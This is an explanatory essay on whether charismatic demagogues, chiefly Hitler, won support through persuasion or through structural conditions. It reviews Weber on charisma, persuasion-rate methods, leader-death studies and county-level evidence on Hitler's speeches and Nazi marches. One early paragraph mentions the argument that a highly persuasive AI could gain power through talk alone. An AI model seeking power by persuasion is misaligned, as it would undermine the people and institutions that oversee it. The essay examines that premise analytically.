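# Whether charismatic demagogues show the power of persuasion or of structural conditions

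## The question and how it can be tested

A demagogue is a leader who seeks power by appealing to popular grievances and prejudices, usually against an elite or an outgroup. The standard twentieth-century examples are Adolf Hitler and Benito Mussolini, who became dictators of Germany and Italy, and two Americans of the 1930s who did not become dictators: Charles Coughlin, a Catholic priest with a national radio audience, and Huey Long, governor and then senator of Louisiana. All four were known as exceptional speakers, but they also worked in times of economic or political crisis, so it is hard to say how much of their success came from their speaking.

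One answer, the persuasion reading, is that people heard the demagogue, came to believe things they had not believed before, and gave him their votes or their obedience. This reading often goes with the word charisma, which the sociologist Max Weber used for authority that rests on followers' belief in a leader's extraordinary qualities. The structural reading is that the demagogue succeeded because of structural conditions, meaning circumstances he did not create by speaking, and that some other man would have done about as well in his place. *Examining a Most Likely Case for Strong Campaign Effects* (Selb and Munzert, 2018), a study of Hitler's speeches, lists such conditions as mass unemployment, weak support for democracy, popular detachment from the established parties and weak institutions. Historians have the same dispute, between the study of "Great Men" and a materialist history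 of collective movements. History Today's *Personality Flaws* uses these terms to introduce the work of Ian Kershaw, Hitler's biographer.

Asked by the Carnegie Council about his book on twelve European leaders, Kershaw said he had wanted to know whether they made history or were made by it, and answered, "In a sense of course it is both." He considers nearly all of the twelve products of crisis. According to *Personality and Power by Ian Kershaw* (2022), The Irish Times' review of the book, Kershaw presents Hitler as propelled and enabled by vast structural forces, but still the "prime mover" of the catastrophe that followed.

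The answer "both" is too vague to test. A more precise mixed reading is that skill matters only when the conditions are present. A gifted speaker fails in a calm and prosperous country, but in a crisis he wins more support than a dull one would. The three readings lead to different predictions. If the demagogue changed minds, his vote should rise where people heard him, even among those with no earlier leaning his way. If conditions produced his support, his vote should rise about as much in places he never reached. On the mixed reading, hearing him should have a large effect where grievance or prejudice already existed and little or none elsewhere.

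The question now comes up in discussions of artificial intelligence because some writers take the careers of demagogues as evidence that a machine more persuasive than any human could gain power by talk alone. The strength of that inference depends on how much of the demagogues' success came from their persuasion.

### The Nazi vote, 1928 to 1933

Hitler's rise is the best test case because Germany held five parliamentary elections in under five years and kept detailed local returns. The national figures below come from *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015).

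| Date | Event | Nazi share of the vote |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 May 1928 | Parliamentary election | 2.6% |
| 14 September 1930 | Parliamentary election | 18.3% |
| 31 July 1932 | Parliamentary election | 37.3% |
| 6 November 1932 | Parliamentary election | 33.1% |
| 30 January 1933 | President Hindenburg appoints Hitler chancellor | |
| 5 March 1933 | Parliamentary election | 43.9% |

Hitler also ran for president in the spring of 1932. He took 30.1% of the vote in the first round and 36.7% in the runoff, which the incumbent, Paul von Hindenburg, won with 53%.

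The Nazi vote rose sharply between 1928 and 1932, and the Depression began during that rise. Even at the party's peak in July 1932, almost 63% of voters chose someone else, and in November it lost 2 million votes, as History Today points out. Hitler became chancellor less than three months later. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum attributes his appointment to the Nazis' mass support, while History Today stresses that the voters did not put him into power directly. The two statements are compatible, since a large vote can be necessary for an appointment without being enough for it, but they differ in how much of Hitler's rise to power his oratory could explain.

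The March 1933 result needs separate analysis because Hitler's government by then controlled the police and the radio, an emergency decree had suspended most civil liberties, and the Communist leaders were under arrest. Adena and colleagues call the election semi-competitive. The Nazi Party's 43.9% of the vote therefore does not measure the effect of speeches alone.

### Four ways to raise a vote

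If a demagogue speaks in a town and his party does better there at the next election, there are at least four possible explanations.

Activation means getting people to act on a predisposition, an attitude or loyalty they held before they heard the message. For example, a demagogue activates a man who already despises the republic but usually stays home on election day by getting him to vote against it. Conversion means changing a person's view to one they did not previously hold or lean toward.

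The distinction owes a good deal to research prompted by Hitler's propaganda. Paul Lazarsfeld, a refugee scholar who had seen the influence Hitler seemed to wield through it, interviewed voters repeatedly in Erie County, Ohio, during the 1940 presidential campaign, looking for signs that a campaign could manipulate the public at will. According to Selb and Munzert, he and his colleagues found that the campaign mostly activated predispositions voters already had. The finding shaped decades of research on "minimal effects", but it came from an American contest between two well-matched sides, one of the least likely settings for a strong effect.

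Coordination changes what people expect others to do. Someone may agree with a movement for years but do nothing because he thinks the cause is hopeless or the risk too great. At a packed rally, he sees that others will act too. His behavior changes even though his opinion of the cause does not. Adena and colleagues describe a variant in which propaganda only signals that certain acts will go unpunished.

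Intimidation can raise a party's share without winning it a single vote. Take a town where 1,000 people vote, 300 of them for the Nazis, for a share of 30%. If street violence keeps 100 of the party's opponents at home next time, the same 300 votes make 33.3%. The worry is a real one for Weimar Germany, where violence was part of how the Nazis mobilized, and Selb and Munzert raise it as a rival explanation for any gain that followed a Hitler visit. Their main measure is less exposed to the problem than most, because they divide Nazi votes by all eligible voters instead of by votes cast. (They chose it for another reason: parties received one seat for every 60,000 votes.)

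Vote totals cannot separate these four, and the line between activation and conversion is blurred even in principle. In the rounded figures of Virginia Tech's *Elections to the German Reichstag, 1928-1933*, the Conservatives fell from 14% in 1928 to 6% in July 1932, while the Catholic Centre Party held steady at 15% or 16%. Some of the Nazi surge may therefore have come from voters who were already nationalists. Depending on which attitude is considered, such a voter was either activated, because he acted on an old nationalism, or converted, because he now backed a party that meant to abolish elections. The distinction still matters because activation requires people who are already sympathetic and conversion does not. Only conversion on a large scale would support the idea that a speaker can persuade a population of anything.

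### Why a surge after a campaign proves little

Selb and Munzert remark that many historians have simply inferred the power of Hitler's speeches from the Nazi Party's surge at the polls. At first sight, the timing strongly supports that inference. In March 1925 the Bavarian government barred Hitler from speaking in public, and many other German states followed. Attendance at party meetings fell, and the party did badly in several state elections. Bavaria lifted its ban in March 1927. Over the next six years Hitler made 455 public appearances before a total of at least 4.5 million people, by Selb and Munzert's estimate, and the fringe party became the largest in the country.

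But too much else happened in those years to isolate Hitler's effect. American lenders recalled their loans after the crash of 1929, the governing parties lost support, and the Nazi organization spread. Hitler had also been free to speak in Bavaria for more than a year by the election of May 1928, when his party got 2.6% of the vote. Prussia, the largest state, kept its ban until that November, so the result is only weak evidence against his power to persuade. Any claim about his effect depends on what would have happened in Germany in the same years without him, which nobody can observe.

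Comparing places within Germany avoids part of the difficulty, because some towns heard Hitler speak and others did not. A simple comparison can still mislead, because campaigners choose where to go. If a candidate visits places where his support is growing anyway, the visits will look effective even when they do nothing. Hitler's itinerary seems to have had the opposite bias, which would make his speeches look less effective than they were. Selb and Munzert found that he tended to speak where the Nazis could be expected to gain less, perhaps because he favored populous urban areas, where the party did worse.

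The usual remedy is difference-in-differences, which compares the change over time in places exposed to something with the change in similar places that were not. If, to use invented figures, the Nazi share of the vote rose from 18% to 37% in counties Hitler visited and from 18% to 35% in similar counties he did not visit, the estimated effect of his visits would be 2 points, the difference between the 19-point and 17-point rises. Because the method looks only at changes, fixed differences between the two groups, such as religion or a long conservative tradition, do not affect the estimate as long as their influence on the vote stays the same.

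The comparison depends on the assumption of parallel trends, which is that without the visits, the two groups would have changed by the same amount. Researchers can't verify this directly, but they can make it more plausible by choosing the comparison places carefully and checking whether the groups moved together earlier. Selb and Munzert first estimated how likely each county was to receive a visit, using the size of its electorate, the closeness of the last race, the distance to an airfield and other facts. They then paired each visited county with an unvisited one that had been about as likely to receive a visit, leaving out counties close enough for people to have traveled to the speech. They found no sign that earlier trends differed for the parliamentary elections of 1932 and 1933. They could not check this for 1930 because the party had not run under its own name in 1924.

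Difference-in-differences can measure what a speech or a broadcast added in a particular place, on top of everything else the party was doing. It can't measure Hitler's overall effect, because the subtraction removes anything that affected the whole country equally. If his main contribution was to hold a quarrelsome party together, or to give it a face that people knew from the newspapers, he raised the vote in visited and unvisited counties alike, and the estimate will miss it. County returns also can't show who changed their vote. The people who came to a rally may already have been supporters who then went home and persuaded their neighbors.

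### The persuasion rate

A difference in votes is also hard to interpret until one knows how many people the message reached and how many were left to persuade. Economists therefore often convert it into a persuasion rate: the share of people reached by a message who change their behavior because of it, among those not already behaving as the message asks. DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2010), in *Persuasion*, a survey of the evidence, give the formula, here as a fraction instead of a percentage:

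f = (yT − yC)/(eT − eC) × 1/(1 − y0)

T is the group with more exposure to the message, and C is the comparison group. The shares of each group that do what the message asks, such as voting for a party, are yT and yC. The shares that receive the message are eT and eC. The share that would have done what the message asks even with no message is y0.

Suppose a party's broadcasts reach 40% of eligible voters in one set of towns and 10% in another. The party wins the votes of 35% of eligible voters in the first set and 32% in the second, and would have won 31% in both without the broadcasts. Dividing the difference in votes (0.03) by the difference in exposure (0.30) gives 0.10. Dividing that by 0.69, the share of eligible voters who would not have voted for the party without the broadcasts, gives about 0.145, or 14.5%.

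A count of 1,000 voters in the first set of towns shows why this is right. Without the broadcasts, 310 would support the party and 690 would not. The broadcasts reach 40% of those 690, or 276 people. If 14.5% of the 276 change their vote, the party gains 40 votes and goes from 310 to 350, which is the 35% in the example.

In practice, researchers seldom know y0. They can calculate it from the other four numbers if exposure is random and the rate is the same in both groups, and the 31% above comes from that calculation. But they often just use yC in place of y0, which would give a rate of 14.7% here.

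A message can have a high persuasion rate and still barely change the result if few people hear it and most of those already agree. In a hypothetical example from DellaVigna and Gentzkow's survey, letters urging people to vote reach a tenth of a group, and 80% would have voted anyway. If turnout rises by one percentage point, the letters have persuaded half of the recipients who would otherwise have stayed home, a rate of 50%. The survey also gives rates from a real election, in New Haven in 1998, of 15.6% for door-to-door canvassing and 1.0% for mailed cards. Both figures concern turnout, which is probably easier to shift than a choice of party.

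DellaVigna and Gentzkow treat the persuasion rate as varying with the quality of the message and with what the audience already believed. They count only the effect of messages as persuasion and exclude payment and outright coercion, though estimates based on election returns from a violent period may include some effect of intimidation. The rate combines activation, conversion and coordination without distinguishing between them. In *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion*, the econometricians Sung Jae Jun and Sokbae Lee showed that the commonly used measure generally fails to estimate the true causal rate and often overstates it.

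Jun and Lee later showed how to estimate a persuasion rate from difference-in-differences in *Learning the Effect of Persuasion via Difference-in-Differences* (2024). They assume "no backlash", meaning that the message drives away nobody who would otherwise have done what it asks. This assumption is doubtful for demagogues. If a speech wins over 60 people and repels 20 who would have voted for the party, the party gains only 40 votes. Jun and Lee prove that when there is backlash, the calculated rate is a lower bound on the share of people the speech persuaded. An estimate near zero can therefore mean that the speech swayed almost nobody, or that it won and lost followers in about equal numbers.

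## What charisma is and whether leaders have measurable effects

The word charisma comes from early Christianity, where it meant a gift of grace, and people now use it loosely for personal magnetism. Weber (1922) gave it a narrower sense in *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, the English version of part of his *Economy and Society*. He wanted to know why people accept someone's right to command them. Under legal authority, they obey whoever holds office under the rules. Under traditional authority, they obey the person whom custom puts in charge, such as a hereditary chief. Under charismatic authority, they obey one individual because they believe he is exceptional, for example a prophet, a war hero or a savior.

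The definition does not depend on whether the belief is true. Weber counted shamans as charismatic. He also counted Joseph Smith, the founder of Mormonism, though less confidently, since he thought Smith might have been a sophisticated swindler. Another of his examples was Kurt Eisner, the socialist who led the revolution in Bavaria at the end of the First World War, whom he saw as an intellectual carried away by his own success as a demagogue.

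### Weber's theory

For Weber, charismatic authority exists only where followers recognize it. He described this recognition as complete personal devotion, "arising out of enthusiasm, or of despair and hope." But the leader himself believes that he has a mission and that people have a duty to recognize it. *Charisma disenchanted* (2013), a chapter on Weber and his critics, presents charisma as a social status that owes more to followers' recognition than to the leader's magnetism, and argues that Weber thought so too. That reading of Weber is open to some doubt, since he also calls charisma "a certain quality of an individual personality".

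Followers can withdraw their recognition of a leader. If he goes a long time without success, and above all if his leadership brings them no benefit, his authority will probably disappear. Weber's example was the Chinese emperor, who had to do public penance after a drought, flood or lost war, and might even have to abdicate. Kershaw later applied this idea to Hitler, whose popularity in power depended heavily on a run of successes.

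Charismatic rule is also badly suited to ordinary administration. In its pure form, the leader has disciples instead of officials. They have no fixed duties, salaries or careers, and they live on gifts or plunder. A movement needs more regular arrangements to outlive its founder or give its members a steady living. Weber called the move to such arrangements routinization. Followers may come to believe that the leader's heirs inherit the same exceptional powers, or they may attach that belief to an office and revere whoever holds it. In a political movement, members who first served out of devotion may come to serve largely for paid posts and party rank.

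Weber's theory of charisma includes both the leader and the situation. The leader has to do something that people take as a sign of exceptional powers, and people are readier to see such a sign when they are desperate, though enthusiasm can have the same effect. Weber also thought that charisma could convert people by giving them a "completely new orientation" toward the world. This conflicts with the view that demagogues only collect support that already exists.

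But he warned against treating obedience as proof of belief. People may feign loyalty because they benefit from it, or submit because they are helpless and see no alternative. The crowds that cheered a dictator after he took power are therefore weak evidence of his charisma.

### The danger of circular reasoning

Weber's theory is hard to test because success is both a result of charisma and a source of it. An observer who finds devoted followers around a successful leader cannot easily tell whether the devotion or the success came first.

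The followers may also be wrong about what their leader achieved. In 1985 the organizational researchers James Meindl, Sanford Ehrlich and Janet Dukerich named a common error the "romance of leadership." *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Romance of Leadership* (2007) defines it as the tendency to hold leaders responsible for a company's performance while disregarding other factors that might have influenced it. When sales rise because the economy is growing, for instance, employees may credit the chief executive. Collinson and colleagues point out that the 1985 paper criticized academic researchers as well as the public for this error.

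The same error could easily affect accounts of demagogues. A man who joined the Nazi Party in 1932 might sincerely have credited its rise to Hitler's genius, even if the Depression had brought in most of the new voters. His testimony is poor evidence of why the party grew, though it is good evidence of what he believed. Even a mistaken belief could matter, however. If people obey a leader because they wrongly credit him with a success, he has charismatic authority in Weber's sense.

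In *The Spellbinders* (1984), the political scientist Ann Ruth Willner treated charisma as a relation between leader and followers that a leader can help to build instead of waiting for a crisis to produce it. *Just Words?* (Antonakis, d'Adda and colleagues, 2021) places her book in an early literature that was mostly descriptive. Case studies of this kind can show how a leader presented himself and how people responded, but not how many would have followed him if he had spoken less well.

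From the 1980s, psychologists tried to measure charisma, mainly by asking people to rate leaders on questionnaires. The most common one, the Multifactor Leadership Questionnaire, includes ratings of whether a leader instills pride, respect and trust, which are effects on followers. Van Knippenberg and Sitkin (2013) object in *A Critical Assessment of Charismatic—Transformational Leadership Research* that a leader without such effects does not count as charismatic, so a finding that charismatic leaders are effective is partly true by definition.

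Van Knippenberg and Sitkin also found no clear rule for deciding which behaviors count as charismatic. They cite correlations of 0.71 between charisma and "ethical leadership" and 0.73 between the questionnaire and "participative leadership", where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Apparently, people who like a leader tend to rate him highly on everything. They recommended that researchers abandon the concept, and admitted that their own earlier studies had the same faults.

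Writers can make this mistake without using a questionnaire. If a writer calls Hitler charismatic because millions of people followed him, charisma can't then explain why they did.

### Testing a charismatic speech against pay

One way to avoid a circular definition of charisma is to define it by what a speaker does. In *Charisma*, a review of the concept's history and problems, Antonakis, Bastardoz and colleagues treat it as a form of signaling in which the leader conveys information through symbols, values and emotion. A researcher can then code a speech for these features without knowing whether the speech worked.

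The coding scheme has twelve tactics. Nine are verbal: metaphors, rhetorical questions, stories, contrasts, three-part lists, moral conviction, statements of what the group feels, ambitious goals, and confidence that the group can reach them. The other three are gestures, facial expressions and an animated voice. Antonakis and his colleagues believe that people can learn these tactics, which would make charisma more a skill than a gift.

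Antonakis and colleagues tested the tactics on people doing a real job. In November 2013, Birmingham Children's Hospital needed workers to stuff about 30,000 fundraising letters into envelopes. The researchers hired temporary workers through an agency, and 106 came to one of 15 instruction sessions without knowing they were in a study. Each session ended with a five-minute speech by a professional actor about the importance of the campaign, and the workers then took their materials home.

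The researchers randomly assigned the sessions to three conditions. In one, 35 workers heard a plain speech and received a fixed £28.40. In another, 41 workers received the same pay but heard a charismatic speech that made similar points. The charismatic speech used 44 verbal tactics in 48 sentences, while the plain one used 16 in 41. The remaining 30 workers heard the plain speech and could earn an extra 12 pence for every envelope after the first 220.

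Workers on fixed pay who heard the plain speech completed 231 envelopes on average. Those who heard the charismatic speech completed 271, or 17% more, and those with the extra pay completed 278, or 20% more. The difference between these two groups could easily have been due to chance. Random checks found no loss of quality in either group.

The effect is large for a five-minute speech, but the evidence for it is not overwhelming. If the two speeches had worked equally well, a gap this large would have had about a 4% probability of arising by chance, or 5.6% after allowing for the possibility that people in the same session had influenced each other. The comparison with pay also depends on the scheme used. British minimum wage law ruled out paying purely by the envelope, so slow workers did not risk a pay cut.

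More importantly for the question of demagogues, the speech's effect was much closer to activation than to conversion. The workers had already agreed to do the job. The speaker asked them to try harder for a cause that hardly anybody opposes, and no rival speaker argued against it.

Antonakis and colleagues then ran three laboratory experiments with students in Lausanne, using a game in which self-interest conflicts with the good of the group. Each of four players receives 20 points a round and decides how many to put into a common pool. Each player gets back 0.4 points for every point in the pool, so contributing a point leaves the giver with a net loss of 0.6 but gives the group 1.6 in total. If all four contribute everything, each gets 32 points. A player who keeps everything while the other three contribute everything gets 44.

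Before the first of ten rounds, the students watched a video of an actor urging them to contribute. In the second and third experiments, contributions also generated a donation to a children's hospital. The table gives the average contribution out of 20 points.

| Experiment | Participants | Plain speech | Charismatic speech |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Students watch alone | 436, including a group with no speech | 10.1 | 11.2 |
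| Students watch alone, with donations | 300 | 13.6 | 13.9 |
| Students watch together, with donations | 228 | 13.6 | 16.1 |

The two speeches led to a statistically significant difference in contributions, of about 19%, only among the students who watched together. The gap was small in the first round and grew because contributions then fell more slowly among those who had heard the charismatic speech. The students' initial expectations of what others would give did not differ significantly, so the researchers suspect that the speech helped students keep cooperating by giving them a sense of shared identity. This explanation is close to the theory of identity leadership.

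If the researchers are right, part of a rally's power comes from listening in a crowd, but the evidence is thin. They ran the experiments at different times, and the difference in the speech's effect between watching alone and watching together was only marginally significant. In a separate study, they added charismatic tactics to messages that students had written for other players, and contributions did not change.

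These results make it plausible that a skilled speaker gets a stronger response from a willing audience than a dull speaker does. They can't establish how much that matters in an election, where many voters never attend a speech and others come with their minds made up. Selb and Munzert found that Hitler's appearances did little to increase the Nazi vote, even though many who heard him described him as spellbinding.

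### When a leader dies in office

Other researchers have asked whether it matters who leads a country, without examining speeches. Comparing successive leaders is not enough, because economic conditions affect who gains and loses power. If voters throw out a president during a recession and the economy then recovers, the successor may not have caused the recovery.

In *Do Leaders Matter?*, Jones and Olken (2005) studied leaders who died in office of illness or in accidents, because the timing of such a death has little to do with the economy. Among 1,108 national leaders in 130 countries between 1945 and 2000, they found 57 deaths they could use. For each, they compared average economic growth in the five years before the death and the five years after.

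They did not expect growth to rise or fall in general, because a death may remove a good leader or a bad one. Instead, they tested whether growth changed by more than usual, in either direction. In simplified form, their measure is:

J = (1/Z) × Σ [D² / (2s²/T)]

Z is the number of deaths, and D is the change in average growth after each one. T is the number of years in each period, here five, and s² is the normal variance of annual growth in that country. If leaders made no difference, D² would average 2s²/T, and J should be about 1.

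For example, if a country's annual growth has a standard deviation of 6 percentage points, 2s²/T is 14.4. Its square root is about 3.8, so a change of 3.8 points between the two periods would not be unusual.

Jones and Olken found that the variance of changes in growth around leaders' deaths was 31% higher than normal (J = 1.312). From this they estimated that a leader one standard deviation better than average raises growth by about 1.5 percentage points a year. As a check, they moved the supposed dates of death back by five or six years, and the effect disappeared. They also found that growth did not predict when leaders would die.

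The effect came from autocracies, where the estimate was 2.1 points a year. The deaths of democratic leaders had no detectable effect, though a sample this small could miss a modest one. Among autocrats, the effect was strong in countries without political parties and absent in those with them. Jones and Olken conclude that their results come closest to Weber's view, because individuals matter where other institutions are weak.

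That covers only part of Weber's theory. Jones and Olken measured the constraints on a leader but not his followers' devotion, so a dull general who seized power in a coup counts the same as a revolutionary hero. Their examples also suggest that leaders can affect growth through the orders they give. Growth in China averaged 1.7% a year under Mao Zedong, who forced farmers into collectives, and 5.9% afterward. Mozambique's economy shrank by an average of 7.7% a year under Samora Machel, who nationalized all private land, and grew by 2.4% a year after his death. Persuasion may have helped such men mobilize supporters, but growth figures can't separate its effects from those of their power to command.

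Jones and Olken excluded assassinations from this study because an assassin may be reacting to conditions in the country. In *Hit or Miss?* (2009), they later compared assassination attempts that killed a leader with attempts that failed, reasoning that luck often decides which attempts succeed. A country was about 13 percentage points more likely to move to democracy after an autocrat was assassinated than after a failed attempt. The death of one person can therefore change a country's political system as well as its economy.

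Both studies concern people who already held power. They make it more believable that Germany would have taken a different course after 1933 under another dictator, but they provide no evidence on whether a less gifted speaker could have won the Nazi vote before then.

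## What Hitler's speeches and Nazi marches did to the vote

Selb and Munzert studied Hitler because a strong campaign effect should be easier to find in his case than in almost any other. Political scientists call this a most likely case, and a theory that fails in such a case will probably fail elsewhere too. In most elections, rival campaigns partly cancel each other out, but Hitler campaigned far more than any of his opponents. He used loudspeakers, and in 1932 he chartered a plane to reach several towns in a day. The Nazis also depended on public meetings more than other parties did, because they had no access to state-controlled radio and the authorities often banned their newspapers.

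Selb and Munzert estimated the size of Hitler's audiences from police and press reports. The Nazi press reported much larger crowds than the police did, so they adjusted the newspaper figures to match the level of the police figures.

| Period before the election of | Public appearances | Average audience |
| --- | --- | --- |
| May 1928 (from March 1927) | 84 | 1,900 |
| September 1930 | 92 | 4,900 |
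| July 1932 | 189 | 18,500 |
| November 1932 | 54 | 16,100 |
| March 1933 | 36 | 5,800 |

The total of 4.5 million counts a person who came three times as three people, though it leaves out 93 appearances with no surviving report of the crowd. Even if every listener had come only once and voted for the Nazis, they would have made up only about 11% of an electorate of some 41 million. In July 1932, about 31% of eligible voters chose the Nazis. Most Nazi voters had therefore never been to one of these speeches, and any effect Hitler's oratory had on them must have come through other people or the press.

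### The speaking bans

The earliest evidence for the power of Hitler's speeches is that governments tried to stop them. After his release from prison at the end of 1924, he got the ban on his party lifted by promising that it would respect the constitution. On 27 February 1925 he relaunched it in Munich with a speech so inflammatory that the authorities canceled his next five appearances. On 9 March, Bavaria banned him from speaking. Other states also banned him from speaking, but neither they nor Bavaria banned the party again.

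Governments that banned Hitler from speaking but left his party legal evidently thought that he was the danger. The party declined during the bans and rose after they ended, which seemed to prove them right. This evidence mainly shows what officials believed, though Selb and Munzert accept that it looks compelling. The police were also watching Nazi meetings more closely during the bans, which could have kept people away even if Hitler had been speaking. Officials also soon changed their minds. After the party's poor results in several state elections, the view spread that it would be no threat even with Hitler free to speak, and Bavaria lifted its ban.

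### Comparing visited and unvisited counties

For a better test, Selb and Munzert collected the date and place of every known Hitler appearance, mostly from a scholarly edition of his speeches and writings. They then applied difference-in-differences to pairs of similar places, chosen from about 1,000 counties and independent towns.

They counted a county as visited if its main town lay within 10 kilometers of a speech given since the previous election. They excluded counties whose main town lay 10 to 20 kilometers from a speech, because these were too close to serve as comparisons. For the July 1932 election, this left 219 visited counties and 632 possible comparisons, with 149 excluded.

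When they estimated how likely Hitler was to visit each county, they included his earlier visits, the strength of the local party, and speeches by Joseph Goebbels, the party's second most important speaker. Goebbels tended to speak in the same places as Hitler, so if they had left out his speeches, they might have credited Hitler with votes that Goebbels had won. They dropped visited counties that had no close match among the unvisited ones, which left 160 pairs for July 1932. The dropped counties were probably so attractive to a campaigner that Hitler had visited nearly every county like them.

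When comparing counties, Selb and Munzert gave more weight to those with more voters. The table shows the results as percentages of all eligible voters. The last column shows the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, calculated from the standard errors in their appendix.

| Election | Pairs | Change in unvisited counties | Estimated effect of a visit | 95% range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
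| September 1930 | 75 | +12.7 | +0.4 | −2.0 to +2.8 |
| April 1932 (presidential runoff) | 26 | +4.0 | +1.2 | +0.2 to +2.2 |
| July 1932 | 160 | +19.3 | −2.3 | −4.1 to −0.5 |
| November 1932 | 84 | −4.9 | +0.2 | −0.6 to +1.0 |
| March 1933 | 36 | +11.1 | +0.5 | −0.9 to +1.9 |

Three of the five estimates are within half a point of zero. The ranges are fairly wide, especially for 1930, but even the top of the 1930 range is small compared with the party's gain of 12.7 points in counties that Hitler did not visit.

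The one clear gain from Hitler's speeches came in the presidential runoff of 10 April 1932. Hindenburg had narrowly missed a majority in the first round, and he issued an emergency decree that left only six days for campaigning. He made no public appearances. Hitler campaigned by plane for the first time and gave 21 speeches, on some days in five places. Hertie School's *Hitler’s campaign appearances had little effect on election results*, a press release about the study, puts his gain near where he spoke at one to two percentage points, which was far too little to win him the presidency.

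Selb and Munzert think the speeches may have worked here because the campaign was so short, intense and one-sided, which gave voters little time to forget them or to hear a reply. That's plausible, but the estimate rests on only 26 pairs of counties and is no stronger statistically than the result for July 1932, when the party did worse where Hitler had spoken. If the April figure is proof that his speeches won votes, the July figure is equally good evidence that they lost votes three months later. Perhaps they did repel people, but a more mundane explanation is that the matching did not fully correct for his tendency to speak where the party could expect smaller gains. Matching had already moved the July estimate some way toward zero, from −3.8 points.

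The largest effect was on turnout. Between 1928 and 1930, turnout rose by 8.6 points in counties Hitler did not visit and by only 6.2 points in those he did. The Communists also seem to have done slightly worse where he spoke, while the Nazi vote hardly differed. Selb and Munzert suspect that violence around the rallies frightened opponents away from the polls. Lower turnout would have helped the Nazis only slightly. If 15% of eligible voters support a party, a fall in turnout from 85.9% to 83.5% raises its share of the votes cast from 17.5% to 18.0%. Selb and Munzert found no such pattern in later elections, perhaps because Goebbels had by then brought the party's paramilitaries closer to its official policy of seeking power legally.

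### Checks on the result

Selb and Munzert tried many other versions of the comparison. The Nazis did no better in counties Hitler visited repeatedly than in those he visited once. Crowd size made no clear difference either, although the crowds ranged from 400 people in a gym to an estimated 100,000 at a Hamburg sports field. Leaving out places Hitler had visited before an earlier election, where a lasting effect of his earlier speeches could have hidden the effect of new ones, also changed little.

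The effects of distance and timing are less certain. For 1930, returns from 3,864 municipalities allowed a closer look at the area around each speech. The estimated gain was 2.4 points within 5 kilometers, though the evidence is weak, and 1.0 within 10 kilometers. Within 25 or 50 kilometers, the estimate was negative. A small gain very close to the speech is therefore possible.

Selb and Munzert also repeated the county analysis counting only speeches in the last weeks before each election. If voters soon forget a speech, late ones should have larger effects. For March 1933, speeches in the last twelve weeks were followed by a gain of 2.1 points, but those in the last four weeks by a gain of only 0.4. For September 1930, speeches in the last two weeks were followed by a gain of 7.5 points, but that estimate used only eight pairs of counties, and the figure for the last four weeks was −1.7.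 For July 1932, all the estimates stayed below zero. They call these results inconclusive. The results are compatible with a short-lived local boost in some elections, but not with a consistent one across elections.

### One more speech and a whole career

These estimates measure what one more speech added to the Nazi vote where the party was already campaigning. That effect could be zero even if the party would have won far fewer votes had Hitler never led it.

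The unvisited counties had plenty of Nazi propaganda. *Going Viral* (Caprettini, Caesmann and colleagues, 2025), a study of Nazi marches in Hamburg, reports that the party held 34,000 rallies, meetings and marches across Germany during the 1932 presidential campaign alone. Many of the party's local speakers had learned public speaking by correspondence course. Selb and Munzert were therefore estimating what a visit from Hitler added to an existing Nazi campaign. Their result suggests that an extra event with a local speaker could win nearly as many votes as one with Hitler, or that voters had already heard enough to make up their minds. Some older studies point the same way. Two found that the Nazi vote grew more where the party held more events, and two others found no gain from visits by Hitler. None of the four properly accounted for the fact that campaigners choose where to go.

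A county's vote is also a rough measure of how a speech affected its audience. In a hypothetical county with 100,000 eligible voters, suppose 10,000 go to hear Hitler and half of them already support him. If he wins over a tenth of the other 5,000, his party gains 500 votes, or half a percentage point. That would be impressive for a single speech, yet most of the estimates above are too imprecise to detect it. The data therefore can't show that Hitler was an ineffective speaker, but they do show that his speeches did not produce the Nazi surge of 1930 to 1932 by swinging the vote in the places where he gave them.

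The comparison between counties would also miss any votes that Hitler's fame won him across the whole country. Selb and Munzert doubt that this mattered much, since most of the press was hostile to him, the party's own national paper sold few copies and newspapers were mostly local. But readers still learn about a candidate from a hostile article. *To Constantly Swim against the Tide Is Suicide*, a chapter on newspaper audiences, describes readers of anti-Nazi papers who voted for Hitler anyway, and treats them as evidence that the press had little influence over votes. These readers also show that people could read hostile coverage and still support him, so the comparison may still miss votes won by his national fame.

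Selb and Munzert point out that Hitler's speeches could have served other purposes, such as raising money, recruiting members and making the party look energetic. They could test only recruitment, and found that party membership grew about as fast in visited counties as in similar unvisited ones. But their samples of membership cards were too small to show whether people joined in the days after a speech. They had no measure of Hitler's value in holding the party together.

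In the Hertie School release, Selb and Munzert say that Hitler's charisma as a speaker mattered less than conditions such as mass unemployment and weak institutions. Their comparison can't establish this, because it estimates the effect of a visit, not of unemployment or institutions. Support for that ranking has to come from research on those conditions.

### The Hamburg marches

Caprettini and colleagues studied marches, a different kind of propaganda, and found that they did win votes. On 17 and 20 April 1932, about 13,000 people marched through Hamburg for the Nazis, the second time by torchlight. The two marches stood out because the authorities had just lifted a ban on marches that was in force during the presidential election, and they imposed another before the parliamentary election in July.

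The researchers traced the routes from police files and newspapers. They used the city's address book, which had 400,000 entries, to work out how many households in each voting precinct lived within 200 meters of a march. Their data cover 622 precincts, with about 1,300 votes in each, and six elections from September 1930 to March 1933. Before the marches, the Nazi vote had not been growing faster along the routes than elsewhere.

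Afterward, the Nazi vote share rose about 1.0 percentage point more in a precinct where everyone lived near a route than in one where nobody did (95% range 0.5 to 1.6). The average Nazi gain in the city was 5.6 points. The difference was still there in March 1933, almost a year later. Turnout did not change, so the party probably took these votes from other parties rather than from people who usually stayed home.

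The average effect combines opposite reactions in different precincts. Caprettini and colleagues estimated how a march changed a precinct's chance of ending up above various levels of Nazi support. Marches raised that chance for levels above about 29% and lowered it for levels below. Of the precincts that gave Hitler between 35% and 40% in April, 77% of those near the marches had passed 40% by July, compared with 66% of the others. The marches seem to have backfired in precincts that started between 15% and 20%, where 38% of those near a route passed 20%, compared with 44% of the rest. The precincts friendlier to the Nazis had more shopkeepers and white-collar workers, while half the people in the hostile ones were manual workers.

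The marches also seem to have affected people who lived nowhere near them. The researchers used death records from the 1918 influenza epidemic to estimate which parts of the city had close social ties. The virus spread by personal contact, so if deaths in two neighborhoods rose and fell at the same time, their residents had probably been mixing. In 1932, the Nazis gained more in precincts with strong ties to areas on the march routes where their vote had risen. These indirect gains grew from about a third of the marches' total effect in July to about half in November.

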